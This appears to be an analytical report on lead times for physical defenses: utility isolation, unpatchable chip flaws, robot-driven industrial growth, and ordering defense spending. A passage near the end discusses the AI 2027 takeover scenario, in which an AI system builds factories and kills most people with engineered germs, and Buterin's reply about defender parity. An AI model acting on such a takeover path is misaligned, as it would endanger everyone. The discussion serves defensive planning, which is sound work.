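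When work has to wait for a scheduled shutdown, the time AI saves depends on when the project starts. Suppose a plant shuts down once a year, in April, and surveying, design and purchasing take eight months. If AI labor cuts this to five, a plant that starts in October is ready in March instead of June, so it can use the April shutdown and finish a year earlier. A plant that starts in May saves no time because it would be ready before the next April either way. If start dates are spread evenly over the year, AI saves a quarter of the plants 12 months each and the rest none, an average of three months. Planners can avoid relying on luck by working backward from the next shutdown to choose a start date.

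Utilities may also have to wait for outside help. CISA has begun assessing how well operators can run in isolation, but the regional offices that do much of this work have lost staff through layoffs and forced relocations. The administration has approved 329 new hires to fill critical vacancies across the agency.

### The costs of running by hand

Concord, New Hampshire, runs its water treatment plant with less than half the staff it would need offline. Its superintendent, Jackson Keane, told New Hampshire Bulletin that water systems may one day have to disconnect fully to be safe, but at "a huge cost". Being able to disconnect for a few months is much cheaper than staying disconnected. If a plant needs 10 people normally and 22 to run by hand, and each costs $8,000 a month, staying offline would cost an extra $1.15 million a year, while three months offline would cost an extra $288,000.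 A city would pay that only in a crisis, but it would have to find 12 trained people at short notice. Neighboring utilities could lend staff after a storm, but not if attackers hit them on the same day, as happened in Minnesota.

Staff will also make mistakes. If they make 60 manual adjustments a day and get one in 1,000 wrong, a three-month isolation would produce about five errors. At the same rate, the chance of an error during the 16 hours that Minot spent reading gauges would be 4%. Relief valves and slow gears protect equipment from these errors as well as from attackers, so it makes sense to install them before the first long drill.

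Isolation doesn't remove an attacker who is already inside, as Duncan Greatwood, who runs the security company Xage, points out in Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Urges Critical Infrastructure Providers to Make Plans to Remain Operational*. He sells security products, but the Ukrainian attack supports his point, since the attackers had been inside for months. Isolated systems also miss patches, and staff start carrying files in on USB sticks. The Stuxnet malware, which damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges around 2010, probably crossed onto an isolated network this way. One alternative is a data diode, a device that lets data flow in only one direction. Managers can then watch gauge readings from outside, but nobody can send a command in. The Australian guide warns that a badly installed diode can itself disrupt the plant.

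A power grid is harder to run by hand than a waterworks because it has little storage, so supply has to match demand every second. Each power station does some of this balancing without any network. If the frequency of a 60-hertz grid falls by 0.1 hertz, a typical generator's governor raises output by about 3% of capacity. Many modern governors are themselves computers, so this safeguard is weaker than it was when governors were mechanical. Over minutes and hours, a control center's computers set each station's output. Operators could do this by phone for a while, but they would have to run extra stations as a reserve. They would find it much harder to coordinate thousands of solar farms and batteries for three months.

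A large grid operator could set a lower goal of supplying a fixed amount of power to the customers who can't do without it. The July guide recommends setting such targets in advance, in megawatts for electricity and gallons a day for water. Waterworks should be among those customers, since most pumps need electricity even when someone switches them on by hand.

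## Replacing flawed chips and embedded devices

After a cyberattack, a waterworks can usually return to automatic control once staff have cleaned its controllers. If the flaw is in a controller's chip, cleaning doesn't remove it, and the utility may have to wait for a factory to make replacements, as it would for a new transformer.

Nobody can change a chip's circuits after it leaves the factory. The same is often true of boot code, the first program a device runs when it starts. Because boot code checks that the next program is genuine, manufacturers store the boot code in permanent memory to keep attackers from changing it, but this also makes any mistake in it permanent. Wilson (2026) calls such a flaw a "Forever Day" because it lasts as long as the device.

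Kaspersky's *Qualcomm vulnerability* (2026) describes a mistake in the boot code of several Qualcomm chips. Someone who connects a cable for a few minutes can write any data to any address in the device's memory. The affected chips are in modems for industrial equipment, health monitors, bank terminals and car control units. Qualcomm has promised to leave the flaw out of future chips, but it can't repair the ones it has already made. According to MITRE's *Unpatchable Hardware Root of Trust*, Nvidia had the same problem with the chip in Nintendo's Switch console, and only newly made consoles could get the fix.

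### Choosing a remedy

Many hardware flaws don't require new hardware. The times in the table are rough typical values.

| Remedy | How it works | Time | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software workaround | The operating system avoids the faulty behavior | Days to months | May slow the computer |
| Microcode update | The chip loads corrected instructions each time it starts | Weeks to months | Reaches only what microcode controls |
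| Board swap | A technician fits a board with a sound chip | Days per site if the board is in stock | Someone must already make a sound chip |
| New chip design | The maker changes the circuit | A year or more | Existing devices still need a board swap |

Microcode translates a program's instructions into steps for the chip's circuits. OVHcloud's *Microcode management at scale* explains that the original microcode sits in permanent memory, while a patch goes into a small working memory. When the chip reaches a faulty address, it jumps to the patch. The working memory empties when the power goes off, so the computer must reload the patch at every start. Patches also add checks that slow the chip, and some fix only part of the problem.

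One flaw can need different remedies in different products. In 2026 AMD disclosed a flaw in its Zen 2 processors that could give an ordinary program full control of a computer. It supplied firmware (built-in software) for desktop and laptop chips, but advised owners of EPYC 7002 servers to block the flaw through the operating system, according to ServerNews' *AMD предупредила об уязвимости в процессорах на базе Zen 2*.

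### What chipmakers did in 1994, 2018 and 2026

Intel's Pentium processor divided numbers by looking up each step of the answer in a table built into the chip. Sixteen entries were missing, and five of them caused wrong answers, according to *Intel's $475 million error* (2024). Intel considered the problem minor and at first offered new chips only to users who could show that it affected them. IBM then stopped selling PCs with the chip, and on December 20, 1994, Intel agreed to replace every faulty one, according to Tom's Hardware's *It's been 30 years since Intel's infamous Pentium FDIV bug*. Intel took a $475 million charge for replacements and write-offs, according to its annual report, *1994*.

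Before Intel offered to replace its flawed Pentium chips, programmers had found a workaround that detected risky divisions and rescaled the numbers first. Intel replaced the chips mainly because customers had lost confidence in them. It could do so quickly because it was already making corrected chips, and owners could pull the old chip out of its socket. Makers of industrial controllers usually solder the chip to the board, so the owner has to replace the whole board.

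In January 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre and Meltdown, which together affected nearly every modern processor. To save time, a processor guesses what a program will do next and starts on it early. It throws away the result of a wrong guess, but the guess leaves traces in the processor's fast memory, and an attacker can work out secrets by timing how quickly that memory responds. Nobody could replace most of the world's processors, so companies issued software and microcode fixes. Some of these fixes slowed chips significantly or stopped computers from working at all, according to TechRadar's *Notorious Spectre CPU vulnerability returns hitting JIT engines via side channel attacks*.

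In early tests, the Meltdown fix slowed everyday use by a few percent and some server programs by up to about 30%. If a data center is already full and its servers slow down by 10%, it needs 1,111 servers to do the work of 1,000, so a software workaround can also create demand for hardware. Intel's first processors with a Meltdown fix in the circuits went on sale in August 2018, 14 months after Google researchers told the company about the flaw. Server versions followed in April 2019.

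Researchers keep finding ways around the workarounds. Bada (2026) reports in *Huit ans après Spectre, des chercheurs contournent encore eIBRS et Safe RET* that in August 2026 two MIT researchers used a gap of a few nanoseconds in Intel's and AMD's protections to read a Linux password file in 18 minutes. AMD issued a fix, while Intel chose to pay the researchers a bounty.

The newest flaws, Mior and Skyfall, became public in November 2026. They affect AMD server chips with a feature meant to stop a cloud company from reading its customers' data. While the server starts up, Mior corrupts the table that records who owns each page of memory, and it worked in all 1,000 attempts. Skyfall uses gaps in AMD's fix for flaws disclosed in July 2025 to read data left behind in the processor. Both attacks require control of the software that runs the customers' virtual machines.

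AMD's firmware for Mior and microcode for Skyfall are dated August 12. According to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026), AMD planned to send server makers the platform firmware for Skyfall in November and for Mior in December, and fixes for embedded chips later. Customers then have to get the update from their server maker and install it. The fix takes three to four months to reach server makers even though nothing has to be manufactured. AI labor could shorten each company's testing, but the companies would still have to pass the fix along.

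### How long a corrected chip takes

If no workaround is good enough, the maker has to produce a new version of the chip. The table follows a hypothetical, fairly simple chip for an industrial controller. The wafer time is the average in EMSNow, which gives 14–20 weeks for advanced chips. The packaging time is the midpoint of the 4–8 weeks given by ECIA, a trade association. The other times are assumptions.

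| Step | Weeks | What AI labor can shorten |
|---|---|---|
| Redesign the faulty circuit | 8 | Most of it |
| Verify the design in simulation | 12 | Much of it |
| Make the masks (stencils for printing the circuit) | 4 | Little |
| Process the silicon wafers | 12 | Little |
| Package and test the chips | 6 | Little |
| Qualify the chips | 12 | The analysis and paperwork |
| Ship the boards | 2 | Almost nothing |
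| Wait for the plant's yearly shutdown | 26 | Nothing |
| Total | 82 | |

Qualification tests whether the chips will last. In one common test, engineers run samples at high temperature for 1,000 hours, or almost six weeks. The example assumes that the maker processes the whole order before the results are in, so a failed test would waste the order.

If AI labor made redesign and verification ten times faster, they would take 2 weeks instead of 20. The total would fall from 82 weeks to 64, a 1.28-fold speed-up.

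AI labor might save more time by preventing a failed first attempt. If the first chips don't work, the maker has to redo the masks, wafers and packaging, which adds 22 weeks. Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets* reports that 14% of chip projects in a 2024 survey got a working chip on the first attempt, compared with about 30% historically. A maker who corrects one circuit in a working chip should succeed more often.

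AI tools have sped up some design tasks. In 2021 Google researchers reported in *Nature* that their software could arrange the main blocks of a chip in under six hours, a job that took engineers months. Other researchers later disputed the claim that the software's layouts were better than those of existing tools. Whole projects don't seem to have become faster. Verification Academy's *2026 Functional Verification Study*, a survey of 604 participants, found that first-time success was still falling and that most projects were behind schedule. Chips are getting more complex, which may hide some of the gain from AI tools.

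Wafers spend most of their time in the factory waiting for a machine, according to EmbeddedRelated. A manufacturer can therefore rush an urgent batch by moving it ahead of other customers' wafers, though it can't do this for every customer. It can also store partly finished wafers and resume production from them if the correction changes only the wiring in the upper layers, which might halve the 12 weeks. A new manufacturing process takes longer, about 24 weeks according to EMSNow, because engineers have to run test wafers, look for defects, adjust the machines and run more wafers.

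The most advanced chips also depend on machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. *The Universal Bottleneck* (Saville, 2026) estimates that the only company making these machines builds 48 a year and would need five to seven years to double that, and that a new chip plant takes three to four years. Industrial controllers mostly use older kinds of chip that don't need these machines. According to EmbeddedRelated, manufacturers won't add production lines for older chips until someone guarantees enough orders to keep them busy.

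### Devices that stay in service for decades

The average car on US roads is more than 12 years old. In 2022 the FBI put the working life of medical hardware at 10 to 30 years, and industrial controllers often run for 20 years. A chip's maker may stop issuing fixes long before the device is retired. Since 2023, US law has required makers of new internet-connected medical devices to plan for security updates, but the law doesn't make older hospital machines updatable. Changing the chip in a heart monitor or a brake controller means repeating the device's safety certification.

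The move to quantum-resistant encryption creates a similar problem. Many devices that accept only signed updates check the maker's signature with a public key stored permanently in the chip. A large quantum computer could work out the maker's secret key from the public one and sign malicious updates that every such device would accept. Newer signature methods resist this, but boot code written for the old method can't use them. Some chips also lack the memory for them, because a signature under one of the new US standards takes at least 2,420 bytes, compared with 256 for a common older type.

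If the quantum computer arrives in 2035 and a controller lasts 20 years, counting back as in Mosca's rule gives 2015 as the latest safe purchase date. Controllers bought since then would need to be replaced early or isolated. A utility that buys controllers in 2027 should therefore require boot code that already accepts quantum-resistant signatures. A sensible first job for AI labor is to search purchase records and manuals for devices with fixed keys, since few owners have a list of them.

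### Shortages of memory and chips

In the third quarter of 2024, buyers in the computer industry waited an average of 14 weeks for chips and 12 for memory, according to TechInsights' *Power semiconductor for EV charging*. Memory has been scarce since late 2025, largely because manufacturers have shifted production to the types that AI data centers buy. More investment may not end the shortage quickly. The industry association SEMI finds that output grows more slowly than investment because spending now goes mostly into making complex processes more efficient.

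A missing part can delay a whole board. In 2021 carmakers parked nearly finished vehicles because they lacked chips worth a few dollars. Suppose a utility needs 5,000 new controller boards, and the maker can supply 200 a month beyond its regular orders. Delivery would take 25 months. If four other utilities with the same flawed chip also order 5,000 each, delivering all the boards would take more than ten years unless the maker increases production. As with transformers, data centers may outbid the utilities, which might then get fewer than 200 boards a month.

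### What a buyer can do in advance

| Choice | Helps against | Doesn't help against |
|---|---|---|
| Updatable parts | Mistakes in code, outdated keys | Many circuit flaws, or a maker that stops issuing updates |
| Second source (a compatible chip from another maker) | Shortages, a flaw in one maker's chip | A flaw that both chips share |
| Stored spares | Shortages, damaged boards | A flaw in the spares themselves |
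| Memory-safe processor | Many programming mistakes | Spectre and similar flaws |
| Isolating the device until it retires | Remote attackers | Anyone with physical access |

Adding a second source for a chip is mostly engineering work, so AI labor makes it cheaper. AI can adapt the controller's software to the second chip and write the tests, though people still have to run some of them on real equipment. But the second chip may not be safer. Researchers showed in 2026 that some commercial chips based on RISC-V, an open alternative to Intel's and Arm's designs, are vulnerable to all the main types of Spectre attack. Defenses written for other processors don't carry over directly, according to SC Media's *Spectre vulnerabilities found on commercial RISC-V chips* (2026).

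Memory-safe processors attach limits to each reference to memory and block any access outside them. The best-known design, CHERI, comes from the University of Cambridge and the research institute SRI International. It would probably have stopped the Switch attack, in which too much data overflowed into memory that the boot code hadn't set aside for it. Few products use such processors yet, and owners can't add them to existing devices with an update. They make most sense for equipment that a utility is about to buy and keep for 20 years.

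### Whether hardware replacement is often necessary

Experience since 2018 suggests that owners rarely need to replace hardware because of a security flaw. Software and microcode updates have kept processors with Spectre flaws in use for eight years. Attackers usually have to handle a device to exploit a flaw in its boot code. The Qualcomm flaw requires a cable, and one in Apple's A12 and A13 chips requires physical access, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Unpatchable BootROM Flaw Impacts Apple A12, A13 Chips*. Locking a controller in a cabinet costs much less than replacing it. Kaspersky (2026) reports that cutting the power completely may remove malicious code planted through the Qualcomm flaw.

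Attackers have used few of the flaws linked to Anthropic, and the same is true of flaws in general. Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) quotes a software executive's count of about 95,000 newly catalogued flaws in 2026. The US government added only 217 flaws to its list of those known to be used in attacks, or about one for every 440 newly catalogued.

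The count is weaker evidence about old equipment than about office computers, because it includes only attacks that someone noticed, and few owners monitor the inside of a 15-year-old controller. Workarounds also depend on a maker that still supports the product. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Chipmaker Patch Tuesday* that Intel and AMD disclosed more than 200 flaws in November 2026, with some fixes still pending or unavailable. AI labor may raise the share of flaws that attackers use by making attacks cheaper to build.

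Owners can therefore reserve early replacement for devices that attackers can reach, that no update or workaround protects, and that could cause serious harm if compromised. If 20 of a utility's 400 controllers meet all three conditions, the maker that can spare 200 boards a month could supply them in a few days. The other 380 can wait for their normal retirement date, provided someone has set one and ordered the boards early enough.

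## Whether AI-run factories and building sites will shorten the waits

A utility that orders a transformer now, with a three-year wait, is assuming that transformer factories will keep working much as they do today. If AI systems are running the factories by 2029, or robots are staffing them, a utility that orders then might get its transformer at about the same time as one that orders now. The same is true of boards, masks and air filters.

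AI could speed up physical work in three ways, probably one after another. First, AI systems could direct human workers and existing machines, which mostly requires better software. Then robots could replace the workers, once they can handle objects about as well as people do. Finally, robots could build more robots and the factories that make them, so that output no longer depends on the number of people available. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion*, named for this feedback loop, predicts that the loop will start after AI has automated mental work and will run more slowly, because robots improve more slowly than AI software and a complex factory takes longer to build than an AI system does to train.

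### AI directing people and existing machines

Forethought estimates that having AI direct human workers could raise physical output about tenfold. Workers would wear cameras and microphones, and AI would coach them as they worked and reorganize the factory around them. The best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average worker, the best firms produce about three times as much as the average firm, and people who lose desk jobs might double the manual workforce. Multiplying the highest of these figures gives a twelvefold increase. But the best firms may be ahead partly because they hire the best workers, in which case the estimate counts the same advantage twice.

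A transformer factory that makes 100 units a year and has 250 orders waiting would take 30 months to deliver a new order. If AI direction raised its output by a fifth, the wait would fall to 25 months. A tenfold rise would cut the wait to three months, but only if the factory could also get ten times as much electrical steel, and new production lines for that steel take years to add.

Past emergencies give some idea of what planning and money can do without AI.

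| Product | Change | Period |
|---|---|---|
| US military aircraft | About 6,000 a year to 96,000 | 1940 to 1944 |
| Liberty cargo ships | About 230 days to build one, down to 42 | 1941 to 1943 |
| Chinese masks of all kinds | About 20 million a day to 116 million | Early 2020 |
| 3M's N95 masks | Doubled, then about 4.5 times the starting rate | Two months, then a year |
| Pfizer's Covid vaccine | 110 days to make a batch, down to an expected 60 | Early 2021 |

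US aircraft output doubled about once a year for four years, partly because of new plants, which were slow to reach full speed. Ford broke ground on its Willow Run bomber plant in the spring of 1941 and didn't reach one bomber an hour until 1944. Shipyards got faster by welding large sections ahead of time and building one design more than 2,700 times. Transformer makers can't repeat one design like that while their customers order thousands of different ones. Most of the Chinese masks were surgical masks, and fewer than 2 million a day were N95s. The Pfizer figure is the most encouraging for factories directed by AI, because the company expected to save much of that time by reorganizing work it already knew how to do.

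Building sites have a worse record. The economists Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson found that output per worker in US construction was about 40% lower in 2020 than in 1970, even though builders had gained computer-aided design, scheduling software and better power tools. Economists disagree about the cause, and part of the fall may come from how statisticians adjust for prices, but better planning tools didn't make the industry fast. Crews can move quickly when a government removes obstacles. In 2020, workers in Wuhan put up a 1,000-bed hospital from prefabricated rooms in about ten days. Tesla delivered the first cars from its Shanghai factory less than a year after breaking ground.

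Starting construction sooner often requires faster approvals. US federal environmental impact statements took about four and a half years on average between 2010 and 2018. A US national laboratory is developing AI tools that search old reviews and help staff sort public comments. But Congress made the most direct attempt to shorten the wait in 2023, when it set a two-year limit.

Medical regulators have gone further with AI. The FDA gave its staff an AI assistant called Elsa in 2025, after a scientist in its trial of such tools said that review tasks that used to take three days now took minutes. In a pandemic this would save little time, because people already review quickly. The FDA authorized Moderna's Covid vaccine 18 days after the company applied, so an instant review would have cut only 18 days from a 500-day timeline.

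### What robots can do in 2026

Manufacturers shipped more than 22,000 humanoid robots in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as many as a year earlier, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026). The research firm IDC counted nearly 25,000, as reported in Gasgoo's *IDC* (2026). By the end of September, the year's total had passed 38,000, according to Vedomosti's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026).

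Few of these robots do industrial work. Counterpoint found that more than 60% of those shipped in the first half went to entertainment, research and collecting training data. Manufacturing took 13% and logistics 5%, together about 4,000 robots. Both uses were still at the proof-of-concept stage in the third quarter, according to ITHome's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台* (2026). The think tank MERICS similarly describes the large technology firms' partnerships with UBTech, a Chinese robot maker, as pilots and concept tests.

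Factories already have many robots of other kinds. The International Federation of Robotics counted 5 million industrial robots in operation in 2025, up 9% in a year (IFR, 2026). At that rate the number would double every eight years. These machines work best where engineers have designed the production line around them, so they don't remove the wait for a new line.

The few measurements of humanoid robots at work show that they are slow. At a Chinese plant that makes wheel bearings, about a dozen robots load parts with a success rate above 98%, according to City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In*. They take 35 to 40 seconds per cycle, compared with about 15 for a skilled worker. In Le Café du Geek's *On a vu un robot humanoïde travailler dans une usine automobile*, a reporter timed a robot at a car-parts factory near Madrid and found it at least three times slower than a person. Centrum.cz's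 *Humanoidi v autofabrikách zatím prohrávají s lidmi* reports that a robot at BMW's plant in South Carolina loaded about 90,000 sheet-metal parts in more than 1,250 hours, or about one every 50 seconds. It adds that carmakers almost never publish human times for comparison. BMW's goals for the robot included loading 99% of parts accurately on each shift, according to Assembly Magazine.

A slow robot can still be useful because it can work all day and night. A robot that takes 37.5 seconds a cycle works at 40% of a skilled worker's speed, but if it never stopped, it would do 1.2 times as much in 24 hours as that worker does in an eight-hour shift. UBTech says its robots are at most half as efficient as people and aims to reach 80% by 2027, according to VnExpress' *Humanoid robots only half as efficient as humans*.

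The robots are also learning simple tasks faster. The one near Madrid learned a job from 12 demonstrations in 11 minutes, then completed 200 cycles in an hour on its own, according to Innovation Post's *Novares testa l'umanoide Unitree in fabbrica*. But so far the jobs have been picking up and moving things. City News Service doesn't expect humanoids to do welding or wiring in car factories for at least eight years. Winding a transformer's coils is more like welding or wiring than like loading parts.

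Robots that install equipment would also have to work in buildings they have never seen. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that the US company Figure tested its robots on household tasks, such as folding towels, in 30 unfamiliar homes, and they completed 56% of the trials. A version that had not trained on Figure's recordings of human behavior completed 9%, so the company is improving quickly. But if fitting an air filter took five tasks of that difficulty in a row, a robot that succeeded at each one 56% of the time would finish without help in only about 5% of attempts.

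Most countries would have to import the robots. Chinese manufacturers shipped more than 97% of the world's humanoid robots in the first half of 2026, according to TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026). The US government, which has declared an emergency over foreign-made grid equipment, may not want Chinese robots building transformers.

### Robots that build robots

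Forethought uses two methods to estimate how fast robots could multiply. Both assume today's physical technology, plus AI that can control robots as well as people control their own bodies.

One way to estimate how fast factories could multiply is to start from what existing ones produce. In 2022, US manufacturers produced goods worth about half the value of their buildings and machines. If all of that output went into new factories and machines, the total stock would double in about two years. Forethought thinks better management by AI could make this two to four times faster, cutting the doubling time to a year or less.

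The other method is to estimate how soon a robot could pay for itself. A US manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. Forethought assumes that a robot would work three times as many hours and do twice as much per hour, so its work would be worth $240,000 a year. A robot that costs $100,000 would then pay for itself in five months. Forethought lengthens this to between one and two years because robot makers would have to build new factories, and building them quickly costs more. It then halves the result because AI would replace the people who now do the mental work in robot manufacturing.

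With the Chinese plant's measurements instead, a robot does 1.2 times as much as a worker and earns $48,000 a year, so it takes 25 months to pay for itself, even without counting the cost of new factories. It also can't yet do most of the work of making another robot. Forethought's estimate therefore describes what happens after a breakthrough in robotics, and does little to show when that breakthrough will come.

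Forethought expects the loop to speed up once it starts. As factories make more robots, each one gets cheaper, and the growth rate would double after every one to five doublings in the number of robots. Eventually the number might double in days or weeks, as fruit fly populations can. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) calls such comparisons with animals weak evidence. Epoch would rather have researchers choose one technology, state what AI they assume, and work out how long the technology would take to build. It could name only one public example of this approach, Damon Binder's design for a simple solar power system that an economy with plenty of robots could double within weeks.

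Even a fast loop takes years to matter if it starts small. Suppose it starts with 100,000 humanoid robots, somewhat more than manufacturers are likely to have shipped by the end of 2026. Six doublings would bring the total to 6.4 million, still fewer than the roughly 8 million people who work in US construction. At one doubling a year, that would take six years. If the growth rate doubled after the first three doublings, it would take four and a half years, so a loop that started in January 2030 would get there in mid-2034.

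Forethought points out that car plants and other existing factories could switch to making robots, which would shorten the early years. Ford and other carmakers did something similar in the Second World War, when aircraft output doubled about once a year. Forecasts for the robot market also show steep growth, though slower than that. In an April 2026 article, IDC expects humanoid shipments to pass 510,000 by 2030. Counterpoint projects 50,000 for 2026, so shipments would double about every 14 months.

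### Simulations in which growth stays slow

Jones and Tonetti expect a much slower change, because their model treats every task as a weak link that holds back total output. They estimate that mental work makes up a third of GDP, and in their model, unlimited free AI labor for all of it would raise output by less than 20%.

Jones and Tonetti simulate two scenarios. If AI continues the pattern of past automation, US growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and average income in 2060 is 13% higher than with steady growth. If machines throughout the economy instead improve as fast as computers have, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and income heads toward infinity shortly before 2060 unless some tasks always need people. Jones gave higher figures for this fast scenario in slides from May 2026, with growth reaching 13%. Jones and Tonetti expect that people will probably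 still do some work for decades, such as rewiring a renovated building. Rewiring is much of the work of fitting ceiling lamps in an old school.

Some of the inputs are rough. To measure past automation, the two economists asked ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over in each period, a step they call "heroic". Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that new ideas in the model improve every task according to a fixed pattern, whereas real companies would aim their research at the tasks that hold them back. Coey adds that the model leaves out AI that improves AI and relies on decades of data that reveal little about the past few years, but concedes that suggesting these changes is much easier than building a model that includes them.

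Bayesian Investor argues that slow growth in the model comes almost entirely from tasks that only people can do. He expects general-purpose robots around 2030, which would remove those weak links and leave limits such as energy. He forecasts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. His main evidence is AI's rapid improvement on mental tasks, which he claims will carry over to physical ones. The factory measurements don't support that yet. Jones's counterexample is self-driving cars, which are still spreading more than 20 years after the US military's 2005 race for driverless vehicles.

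The dispute matters less for a single defense than for the whole economy. A government can direct money and talent to one weak link, as Coey's objection implies. US aircraft output rose sixteenfold in four years, far faster than the whole economy. Transformer output could likewise triple while the economy grows by 2% a year, if someone pays for the steel, the plants and the trained winders.

### Which waits would fall first

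| Defense | AI directing people | Robots replacing workers | Robots building factories | What would still take time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masks | Higher output from existing lines, better fitting | Little, since the lines already need few people | More machines for filter fabric | Approval, delivery and fit tests |
| Vaccines | Faster batches, paperwork and recruitment | Filling and packing around the clock | Spare plants | Doses, immune responses and follow-up |
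| Transformers | Shorter queues, shared designs | Winding and assembly, given enough dexterity | New plants and steel lines | Drying, testing and heavy transport |
| Building work | Drawings and crew schedules | Drilling, mounting and ductwork | More lamps and fans | Owners' consent, permits and inspections |

Waits caused by poor coordination could fall soonest. Utilities can approve more transformer suppliers and agree on common designs now, and AI labor can do much of the comparing. A mask maker can reassign fabric between its plants within a day. None of this requires new robots, but managers and workers have to accept the AI's advice.

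A long factory queue is harder to remove because doing so requires more output. AI direction may raise output somewhat, but large increases need either more trained people or robots much more dexterous than today's. Even with no queue, winding, drying, testing, moving and installing a transformer would take roughly three to five months at today's pace.

Most of the wait for vaccines would remain even with perfect factories. Suppose enough doses of Moderna's vaccine had been ready on the day the FDA authorized it. Vaccinating half of US adults takes about 258 million shots, which at the peak rate of 3.4 million a day would take 76 days instead of 158. AI labor might have saved another 99 days on design, paperwork and recruitment. Together, these savings would cut the 500 days to 319, most of which is testing, trials and follow-up.

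Some of the remaining waits come from the law. Many places allow only a licensed electrician to wire a lamp into a ceiling, so a robot able to do the job might still be barred from it, and a person would have to inspect its work. A legislature could change such rules in a week, but it would want evidence that the robots work safely, and collecting that evidence takes time.

### Buterin's argument that defenders would speed up too

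In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Buterin argues that a world fast enough to be very dangerous would also be fast enough to defend itself. He is responding to a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others in which one AI system covers prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels, and in mid-2030 kills nearly everyone with germs that have spread silently. Buterin replies that if the strongest AI can do all that building by 2030, the second-strongest can put lamps, filters and sensors in buildings by then.

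He estimates that better air could cut the spread of airborne diseases fourfold, instant diagnosis threefold and stronger immune defenses 1.5-fold. Multiplying these gives an 18-fold cut, which he thinks is enough to stop even measles. This assumes each measure works equally well when the others are in place.

His claim about installation holds up if the robots exist. Protecting US vital workplaces could take about 25 million far-UVC lamps. If 100,000 capable robots each fitted four lamps a day, they would finish in about two months. Making the lamps would then be the slow step, but robots that could cover a prairie with factories could presumably build lamp factories too.

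Buterin grants that deploying many of these measures quickly looks unrealistic today. He argues that the scenario is inconsistent because it gives one side enormous industrial power and leaves everyone else where they are now. He doesn't predict that anyone will install the lamps by 2030, and his argument depends on several things going right for the defenders.

Defenders need comparable AI and comparable factories. If robots double once a year, a rival who is four months behind, the shortest lag in AISI's estimate for open-weight models, has about 79% as many as the leader. If they double every month, the same rival has about 6% as many. A small delay is therefore most dangerous in the fastest industrial explosion. Buterin adds that the leading AI must not be able to hack every other country's defenses or control those countries' local security forces.

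Owners also have to allow the work. The AI in the scenario takes over prairies without asking anyone, whereas a defender needs permission to enter millions of offices, schools and homes, and many landlords gain nothing from cleaner air. Buterin lists a related condition, that the attacker must not persuade people that defense is pointless. In an emergency, a government could order installation, as Chinese officials ordered the Wuhan hospital built, if the public accepted robots coming into their homes.

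Buterin is answering a scenario in which the attacker waits until industry has already been transformed. An attacker who expected the lamps to be installed would have a reason to strike before then. A person using AI to help design a germ does not need robot factories. If that person released the germ in 2028, people would be relying on today's ventilation.

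## Deciding which defenses to start first

No government can pay for every defense at once, so someone has to choose an order. The advice to start the slow ones first depends on four premises, all of which have to be true of the particular defense:

1. The threat may arrive within the defense's lead time.
2. AI will not shorten the slow steps in time.
3. The defense will still work against the threat.
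4. Early spending will not displace something better.

### Which defenses meet the premises

Attackers have already targeted water systems, as Minnesota's utilities found in July 2026. Nobody can predict when an engineered pandemic would happen, but a natural one could start in any year, and the same masks would protect people from either. The threat from hackers is least certain for transformers, but the risk of gunfire and solar storms can justify buying a few spares even without that threat.

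There is fairly good evidence that AI will not shorten the slow steps before about 2030. Robots do little industrial work so far, and no amount of AI labor shortens the gap between vaccine doses. This is less certain for projects that would not finish until the late 2030s, such as new ventilation in most of a country's buildings, because robots may be able to do much of that work by then. A ten-year project can therefore be a worse candidate for an early start than a three-year one.

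Masks and relief valves should keep working for decades because they depend on how lungs and pipes work. Other purchases are riskier. A controller whose chip accepts only an old kind of signature may be useless once large quantum computers exist. Portable air filters made no difference to infections in English care homes, so buying them earlier would not have helped.

Whether early spending displaces something better depends on what else the money could buy. In 2021, congressional investigators found that nearly half of the Strategic National Stockpile's budget over the previous decade had gone to one anthrax vaccine. Its maker, Emergent BioSolutions, had raised the price by 800% since 1998. Anthrax is a real threat, but some of that money could have bought masks, which the stockpile ran out of in 2020.

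### When waiting brings protection sooner

Suppose a defense takes L years to build if work starts today and L(w) years if work starts after a wait of w years. Starting today finishes in year L, and waiting finishes in year w + L(w). Waiting brings protection sooner only if

L − L(w) > w

Waiting to start a defense makes it finish sooner only if the lead time falls by more than the time waited. A three-year build that starts now ends in three years. If it starts a year from now, it ends sooner only if the build then takes less than two years.

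In *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations* (1999), the astronomers Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues calculated when a researcher should put off buying a computer, assuming that the computing power available at a given price doubles every 18 months. A calculation that would take less than 26 months on a current machine finishes earliest if it starts at once. For a 41-month calculation, the researcher can wait a year, buy a faster machine, and still finish three months sooner.

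Heller (2017), in *Relativistic Generalization of the Incentive Trap of Interstellar Travel*, applied similar mathematics to spacecraft. The top speed of vehicles has doubled about every 15 years since 1804. On that trend, there is no reason to delay a voyage that would take less than about 22 years.

The general rule needs one step of calculus. If the lead time halves every h years, it is falling at first by L × ln 2/h years per year of waiting. Waiting helps only if that rate is above one, which means L must be greater than h/ln 2, or about 1.44h. The best wait is then:

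w = (h/ln 2) × ln(L × ln 2/h)

Waiting to start a three-year build makes it finish sooner only if lead times halve at least every 2.1 years. Transformer lead times instead more than doubled between 2021 and 2025. But if the time needed to review old code halves every six months because of AI, a team with a 24-month review would finish soonest by waiting almost nine months to start. The review would then take 17.5 months, including the wait, instead of 24.

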